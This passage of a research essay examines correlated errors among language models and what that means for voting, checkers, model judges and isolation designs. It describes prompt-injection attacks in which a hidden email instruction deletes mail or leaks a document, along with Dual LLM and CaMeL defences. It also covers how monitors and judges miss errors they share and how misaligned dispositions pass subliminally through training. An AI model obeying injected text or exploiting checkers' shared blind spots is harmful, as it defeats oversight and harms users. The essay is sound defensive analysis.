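Evidence on rewording the prompt is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite work which found that varying the prompt does not raise the limit on what voting can achieve, because the errors remain just as correlated. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which varied prompts did help a system pick the best of several samples. Both results could be true, because picking the best sample requires only one right answer, while a vote requires the right answer to be the most common. Bay and Yearick designed an experiment to test whether varied prompts improve voting but left it for others to run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing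 the prompt for moves the model repeatedly gets wrong, but did not try it.

Changing the order of the answer options can reveal agreement that has little to do with their content. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, so some of the earlier agreement must have depended on an answer's position. Shuffling does not remove every fixed preference, though. GPT-4o kept choosing the same wrong answers in Bradley's test, where the order was random.

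None of these experiments gave the copies different roles, such as critic or accountant. In the closest test, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing kinds of prompt hardly improved votes on programs. A role changes a copy's instructions but gives it no new knowledge. It probably helps most when it directs a copy to something the others would not have examined, and least when all the copies would have examined it anyway and share the same misconception.

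### Checking in a fresh context

A fresh copy can check another copy's answer instead of answering the question again. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. A model can therefore recognise some of the errors it repeats every time, but less reliably than it recognises its occasional errors.

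Repeating a check with the same model adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports on models that judged the same items ten times each. Because a model tended to misjudge the same items every time, its ten judgments were equivalent to only between one and two independent ones. Even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to fewer than two. The correlation did not appear to vary with a model's size or family, or with whether it reasoned by default.

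A checker can also reject right answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls it a rescue when a second method replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression when it does the opposite. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a checker rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If the system replaces every rejected answer, it can rescue at most five answers but may also cause four or five regressions. A checker that catches half the errors may therefore add almost nothing to overall accuracy.

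These results are less favourable than Sion and April's, in which a fresh copy's tests detected 95% of planted faults and the builder's own tests detected 85%. The tasks differed in two ways. Sion and April's planted faults were not the model's own mistakes, so there was no particular reason to expect the fresh copy to share them. The copy also wrote tests for a computer to run, and a test can fail even when the model that wrote it would have judged the program correct.

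## Errors shared by different models

If copies of a model repeat the same mistakes, a designer can replace some of the copies with a different model. This is a kind of forced diversity, so in theory two models could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Published figures suggest very different benefits. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than one in ten of the errors that a Qwen model made every time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

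The two figures are compatible because they cover different questions. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the Qwen model made such an error, including those that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore avoid most of the first model's errors and still usually give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

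### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One belongs to HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other is Helm, a Stanford University project whose questions have four.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
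| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row adds up three effects from the statistical model: one for each of the two models' accuracies and one for the combination of the two. On HELM, this difference in accuracy affects agreement about six times as much as a shared developer does, so using models from different companies removes only a small part of the agreement.

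The random baseline is easy to exceed because it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If a question has one especially plausible wrong option, two models with nothing else in common will often both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, which would make accurate models more likely to choose them.

Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answers so often that chance and tempting wrong options can hardly explain it. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a buyer could have chosen them for diversity and gained almost nothing.

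### Adjusting for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for this. It has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the results. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A.
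2. Calculate the agreement E expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies. If the models give the right option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, then E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).
3. The similarity is (A − E)/(1 − E). It is 0 if the models agree only as often as expected and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose two models agree on 90% of questions with ten options. If each is right half the time, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 27.8% and their similarity is 0.86. The similarity falls to 0.47 if each is right 90% of the time, because E rises to 81.1%.

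Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, to avoid comparing models that derive from one another. On two sets of questions, the more accurate models were also more similar to each other. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

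A similarity above zero doesn't prove that two models learned the same misconception, because the formula for E ignores differences in difficulty between questions, which alone can make failures coincide. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. This partly addresses the concern, but questions grouped as similarly difficult can still vary in difficulty.

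### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim and Goel both found that more capable models agreed with each other more. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite when models wrote programs, where the failures of stronger models were less similar to those of other models. Two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, had a similarity score of 2.40, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

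Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same tests and ignored whether their wrong outputs matched. Their score therefore reflects only the correlation between failures. The invented figures below, for 100 questions with four options, show that this correlation can fall while the other two measures rise:

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
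| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions each gets wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Questions both get wrong | 28 | 4 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 10 | 4 |
| Kim's measure: same answer when both are wrong | 36% | 100% |
| Goel's similarity | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between failures | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The choice of which models to compare probably matters too. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. A strong model can differ from weak ones just by avoiding their simple mistakes. For example, the strongest models never wrote the slow step-by-step calculation that made many other programs run out of time. When Nogueira and colleagues paired two strong models, voting achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain, which suggests that strong models differ less from one another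 than from weak ones.

Faulty answer keys may also inflate the similarity of strong models on multiple-choice tests. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong and every model gives the true answer to those questions, the faulty keys account for 4% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 50%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, so they explain the most extreme agreement better than the general trend.

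In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined the recorded errors of three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on physics questions and attributed some of the errors to the benchmarks or the graders.

Recent models still share errors, but measurements do not settle whether more capable models share more of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, or 67%, compared with 31% expected by chance. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the excess over chance was not statistically significant, but there were only 12 questions to compare. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than expected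 by chance on every dataset.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to support Nogueira and colleagues. It tested 12 models on common-sense questions that contain a trap. The most similar pairs were all made up of weaker open models, and the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. But the paper's published matrix gives the raw rate at which both models fail, which is automatically low for any pair that includes a model that seldom fails.

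As models improve, mistakes peculiar to one model may disappear faster than mistakes common to all. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes this and writes a model's error rate as c + (1 − c)i, where c is the rate of common errors and i is the rate of individual ones. Knight and Leveson had earlier suggested that testing may likewise remove a program's individual faults faster than those it shares with other programs.

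Suppose the rate of errors common to two models falls from 5% to 3%, while the rate at which each model errs independently on the remaining questions falls from 30% to 2%. Each model's total error rate drops from 33.5% to 4.9%, but common errors grow from 15% of that total to 61%. The two models fail together less often, on 3.0% of questions instead of 13.6%, but this is about 12 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, up from 1.2 times. Van der Meulen saw the same pattern in contest programs.

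*Three Ceilings* supports its assumption partly with Kim's and Goel's results, so it adds no separate evidence. Nobody has applied all three measures to the same strong models. On present evidence, two strong models probably agree more often when both are wrong than two weak ones do, but it is unclear whether they also tend more strongly to fail on the same questions.

### Models that judge other models

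Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues studied a simple version, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer whenever its own is wrong. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of better models.

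Goel and colleagues tested nine judges that decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers were correct. The judges marked 39 models on 8,707 questions. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's score for a model and its similarity to that model averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

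In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B right on 67%. But on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%, lower than Llama 3.1 70B's 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. The result can occur without any such preference, because a judge that shares a misconception with the model it grades will mark the matching answer as right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) supports this explanation by linking shared failures to judges that approve too many answers. It also reports shared failures among models without a common origin.

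Model judges also favour their own family when they compare answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges gave their own family an average support of 0.551, compared with 0.483 for other families, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. All four families showed the effect. A ranking that excludes only the judge itself can therefore still favour models that resemble it.

### The same model at every employer

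Correlated errors matter even when the models' outputs are not put to a vote. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model and ranking, 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so these figures do not measure unfair exclusion.

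The researchers also simulated a market in which each employer could hire one person, and used human ratings to judge who was suitable. Employers as a group did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their higher accuracy evidently made up for the lost diversity.

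When all employers used the same model, however, applicants who found a job got one they ranked higher, because those who received offers tended to receive several. But applying to more employers helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random, but only twice as likely when they shared a model.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

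Differences between models' errors can also be useful in training. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes outperforms the weaker model, even though many of the labels are wrong. Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The stronger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 points below the weaker models, which had already trained on the tasks. Training on the weaker models' labels raised the stronger models' accuracy by 7.4 points.

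The gains were larger when the two models' errors were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation reflected differences in accuracy, and it fell to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for them.

To see what a stronger model had learned from a weaker one, researchers looked at questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Training on the weaker model's labels gave the stronger model the right answer to 42.2% of these, so the weaker model had apparently passed on something that the stronger one lacked. The study does not show that making two models less alike would cause larger gains, because nobody can reliably do that without also changing how capable the models are.

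### Similar wording and similar mistakes

Different models can also give similar responses when there is no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. They measured how close the responses were in meaning by turning each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

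Responses to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a rough reference, since any two answers to one request share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains beyond this baseline. We can't tell whether models are unusually repetitive without a matching set of human answers.

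Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible clusters of metaphors, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the new sample, 80.5% of responses used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. Changing the prompt made responses more varied.

None of this shows that the models would make the same mistakes. Two models can both compare time to a river without making an error, and models that phrase an answer differently may still get the same fact wrong. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used 38 models' responses to Jiang's open-ended requests to predict which pairs would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Among models of equal ability, differences in the meaning of their responses barely predicted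 shared errors, with an average correlation of −0.02.

A measure of how the responses were built worked somewhat better. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take less space when it compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x and xy is the two responses joined, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

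Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from the same responses with their characters scrambled, which left mostly differences in order and structure. With ability and meaning held fixed, models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and they suggest this is partly because today's models differ so little.

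### Panels of different models

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. As a rough estimate from the standard formula, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1.9 independent votes at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.9 at 0.34. Mixing families therefore helps, but the gain is small compared with the number of judges.

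Other panels gave similar figures:

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |

All nine judges in the panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

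A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges together beat each judge alone. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models chose among one model's candidate answers, and their consensus beat that model's own choice on all seven benchmarks. A panel of strong recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still disagreed enough for their agreement to be informative.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone if that model is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

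*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends considering correlation when choosing a group's models, because the most accurate models may all make the same error. Tieman and Markou tried this with groups of five. They picked the 200 most diverse of 501,942 possible groups, according to their compression measure, and compared them with equally capable groups. With a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for the other groups. Choosing diverse groups thus removed about a tenth of the wrong answers, and it doesn't require the designer to know which test questions each model gets wrong.

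Measuring how similar models' errors are may be a better way to choose which models to combine than looking at their maker or family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested six arrangements in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The arrangement whose models had the least similar errors gained 10.0 points over a single judge, while the one with the most similar errors gained 3.0. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but in this test the useful difference between models was that one was cautious and the other decisive.

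## What separate contexts protect against when the weights are shared

Using different models removes some shared errors, but many systems run copies of one model and separate only their contexts. Designers do this mainly to divide a hard question into steps that are easier to get right and to keep untrusted text away from a copy that can act on it.

### Dividing a question among copies

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 more, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a group could solve if each member made a small contribution and mostly did not know the larger problem. Dividing reasoning this way would let people supervise each step as well as the final result.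 The copies have the same abilities and presumably the same misconceptions. Dividing the work among them makes harder questions manageable without requiring them to make different mistakes.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried a version of this with a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

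1. The model reads the question and lists simpler subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions.
3. It uses those answers to fill in or revise the remaining subquestions, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads the list of subquestions and answers, and answers the original question.

They compared this with two single-context methods. In one, the model reasons step by step as usual. In the other, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another.

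| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Final answers that change after a mistake is inserted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Both subquestion methods produce the same kind of reasoning, so most of the difference between 29.1 and 9.2 points probably comes from the separate contexts. The remaining loss may occur because the user's suggestion is still in the model's context when it writes the subquestions and gives its final answer.

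Separation lowered accuracy by about four points. Some subquestions made no sense without the rest of the problem, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. Boeing had kept its software engineers in contact with its system engineers to avoid a similar loss of information.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer, and a model that ignores changes to its reasoning, such as inserted mistakes, fails that test. But the more the final answer depends on each subanswer, the more likely one wrong subanswer is to spoil it.

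### Keeping untrusted text from the model that acts

The second purpose is to protect against prompt injection, in which a model reads an instruction hidden in an email or web page and follows it as though the user had written it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two copies with different powers. To summarise an email, they would work as follows:

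1. The privileged copy, which can use tools, reads the user's request and asks for the latest email.
2. The controller, an ordinary program, fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. The privileged copy sees only this name.
3. The privileged copy asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to a quarantined copy, which has no tools, and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged copy tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

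If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's other emails, only the quarantined copy reads it, and that copy cannot delete anything. The privileged copy may see the quarantined copy's output only if software can verify it, for example by checking that it is on a fixed list of categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. An attacker may still trick the user into copying harmful text into a request.

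In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that fixes a flaw in this pattern. Willison illustrates CaMeL with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. A privileged copy could plan the right steps and still send the document to a stranger if somebody had put a false address for Bob in the meeting notes.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL guards against such attacks. The privileged copy receives only the user's request and writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the system checks the call and these labels against a policy, then allows or denies the call. The policy could, for example, block sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

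*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on a computer. A sandbox that permits email cannot stop an injected instruction from sending private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can consider where the data came from. Customers can also use CaMeL without access to the model's weights. But some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance that no information will leak.

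### A question with two parts

One of Radhakrishnan's sample questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Suppose a lead agent splits this into two parts, the year each band formed. For each part, one copy answers, another copy answers again in a fresh context, and the system raises an alarm if the two copies give different years.

Suppose also that the parts have the same mix of easy and hard questions as the earlier worked example. The worker and checker are then both wrong on 3.2% of parts, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The checker is wrong on about 5% of all parts, but on 65% of those the worker gets wrong.

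If the difficulties of the two parts are unrelated, a worker makes at least one mistake in 9.7% of jobs. Checking leaves 6.3% of jobs with an undetected mistake, compared with 0.5% if errors were independent. These figures assume that two wrong copies always give the same year, which is the worst case. If they do so only half the time, the share of parts with an undetected mistake falls from 3.2% to 1.6%.

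An alarm also does not show which copy is wrong. Exactly one copy is wrong on 3.5% of parts, and it is the checker as often as the worker. Always replacing the worker's answer with the checker's would therefore be no more accurate than having no checker.

A checker can do better if checking is easier than answering. If a part asks for a factor of 8,051, finding one takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 takes one division. The worker and checker then have different difficulty functions, θA and θC, even though they share weights. Here θC(x) is the probability that the checker misses a mistake on input x. By the same reasoning as in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the probability of an undetected mistake is E[θA θC]. If the checker misses 1% of mistakes on easy parts and 10% on hard ones, only 0.4% of parts contain an undetected mistake.

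Checking when a band formed offers no such advantage, because a copy without a reference source needs the same fact to check the year as to answer the question. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar divide in a study of 37 models. Checking was more useful for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for tests of knowledge. They measured its benefit as

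verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain from checking is ten percentage points. On average, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family. Stronger models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model may therefore catch far fewer errors than the factoring example suggests, even on tasks that are easy to check.

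### Five causes of failure

How much a safeguard helps depends on why a copy gives a wrong answer:

| Cause | Separate contexts | Vote among copies | Check by a fresh copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination from another step | Help, unless the error is in the result passed on | Helps only if most voters have not read the bad text | Helps if the checker has not read the bad text |
| A random slip | Do not prevent it | Helps a great deal | Helps |
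| A question the model finds hard | Can remove useful information | Helps little, and does harm if most copies give the same wrong answer | Helps if checking is easier than answering |
| A disposition built into the weights | Help only if it depends on text that some copies do not see | Helps little | Helps little |
| An input crafted to mislead the model | Limit the damage | Helps little if every voter reads it | Helps little if the checker reads it |

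Separate contexts protect most directly against contamination. A user's wrong suggestion did much less harm when the copies answering subquestions could not see it. But errors can still spread through the results that one worker passes to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a system that works out sales tax in five subtasks. If a worker classifies a transaction wrongly, the mistake can affect later decisions about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Ten more copies given the wrong classification could vote unanimously for the same tax rate and still be wrong. A checker would need to see the original transaction to catch the mistake.

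Voting works best against random slips. Dividing the work reduces the computation voting needs, because a vote requires several complete answers to match. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step answer is completely right only 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps given to each worker, which is why MAKER used a separate call for every move in the Towers of Hanoi.

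*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied a similar method to a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Giving each move its own context usually worked better than letting a copy make as many moves as it could before starting a new context. This suggests that separating the steps had benefits beyond keeping the text short.

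However, voting on each move did not reliably solve the longer puzzles. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the success rate fell from 76% for 11 pieces a side to 16% for 12 and 0% for 13. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and more votes could not fix those. Length alone does not explain the failures, because GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

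Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the copies more context. When samples disagreed about a move, the system asked for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and took the vote from those longer answers. A mistake in the first move might then lead to a contradiction that the model could detect and correct. With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time. Looking ahead made it slightly less accurate on easy moves, so the best amount of separation depends on which errors are more common.

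Text crafted to mislead one copy will probably mislead another with the same weights, much as one flight plan stopped both NATS systems. A vote or a checker with a fresh context therefore offers little protection if all the copies read the text. Willison also doubted that a model could reliably filter out such attacks, because nobody can predict every form an attack might take. His pattern and CaMeL instead assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what the misled copy can do, though that copy can still write a false summary for the user to read.

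### Dispositions that every copy shares

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a particular way to a certain kind of situation. Training builds dispositions into the weights, so every copy has them. Some are harmless, such as a preference for a certain number, but others affect how well copies can check each other, such as model judges' tendency to favour answers like their own.

Copies with the same disposition can act alike without exchanging messages. A model's policy gives the probability π(a) of each action a in a given context. The probability that two copies in the same context take the same action is the sum of π(a)² over all actions. If one action has a probability of 70% and three others have 10% each, the copies agree 52% of the time. If the policy always chooses the same action, they always agree. Blocking messages between the copies does not change these probabilities.

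Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this kind of agreement in 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 questions with many possible answers, such as to name any city in the world. Some participants simply had to answer, while others had to match or avoid the answer of a partner they could not communicate with. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, always in a fresh context. The table shows how often two answers matched:

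| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies were better than people at giving matching answers and worse at giving different ones. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but they still matched 36% of the time when told to give any answer. Giving copies different personas or making their sampling more random also reduced agreement. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect.

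Copies have trouble differing partly because they all have the same instructions, so nothing determines which copy should take which option. If a lead agent tells every worker to find an original angle, many may find the same one. The lead agent can avoid this by assigning each worker a different angle.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice sometimes depended on culture. Models from one family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

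The studies show that copies can make matching choices without any contact. Naming the same city is not an error, though, and neither study tested whether copies overlook the same problems. If a model tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, a worker may leave it in its answer and a checker may approve it, even if the two copies exchange no messages.

Dispositions can also pass from one model to another during training, even through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

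1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes names cats far more often than before.

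Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that began training from different random weights, and their theory attributed the effect to a shared starting point. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later studies in which misaligned behaviour, not just a harmless preference, passed between models.

Using small Pythia models, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common origin strengthens the effect but is not essential. They compared each student with students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, the student had a stronger preference than every comparison student in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different starting weights and read their training data in a different order, this happened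 in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments it depended on the training settings and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, though Tang and colleagues did find it under those conditions. It also depended on context. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 13% without that instruction.

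Workers in an isolation scheme do not normally train on each other's answers during a job, so subliminal learning does not let one worker influence another. It matters more when developers train a checker on text that the worker's model wrote. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from that text may not stop the checker from learning it, so the checker may resemble the worker more than its developers expect.

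### The case for identical copies

Willison's pattern and CaMeL still serve their purpose when the privileged and quarantined copies have the same weights, because neither design relies on the copies failing independently. The controller and the interpreter are ordinary programs, and they can block a forbidden action however many copies an attacker has misled. The protection depends on the rules and the code that enforces them, so running a second copy of the interpreter will not help if a policy allows an action that it should forbid.

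Confining a worker and making its answers reliable are different goals. A system can prevent a copy from sending a customer's file to strangers even if the copy summarises the file badly. Separation that limits what a worker can do is therefore not evidence that its answers are right.

Identical copies are also easier to test. Test results for one copy apply to all of them, whereas a system with five models needs five sets of tests, plus measurements of how often each of the ten possible pairs fails together. After correcting a fault in the weights, developers can replace every copy at once. Tandem's customers, by contrast, kept encountering known faults because many had not installed the fixes.

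However, any fault that the tests miss is also in every copy, and the results may not apply to contexts the testers did not try. Someone who tested the Qwen model without its standard opening instruction would have seen little sign of its preference for wolves. An isolation scheme gives workers many different contexts, so testing a model "once for all" means testing it in every kind of context the scheme will produce.

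### Other ways to catch errors

Lu's results support using a different model as the checker. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the models got largely different moves wrong in Checkers Jumping, so a second model might have corrected the first. But the leaderboard results show that two strong models can make many of the same mistakes. A different model may also be a worse checker. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier from another company detected fewer planted faults than a fresh copy of the builder did.

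Tests and proofs can check work without relying on the model's dispositions. A few lines of code can reject any illegal move in a puzzle or multiply two factors to check a factorization, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. This works best when the model under test did not write the check, or when somebody has examined the check. The check also needs a correct specification. The inertial units on Ariane 5 followed their specification when they shut down, so proving that they did would not have prevented the loss of the rocket.

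Experiments that paired programs written by people with programs written by models showed that the two make different mistakes, but people are slow and their attention is limited. Willison expected that users who had to approve every action would soon learn to click "OK" without thinking. A system can save people's attention for irreversible actions and for cases where the copies disagree. In the band example, a person who looked only at disagreements would examine about 3.5% of the parts but would never see the 3.2% on which both copies gave the same wrong answer. The reviewer should therefore also examine a random sample of the answers on which the copies agree.

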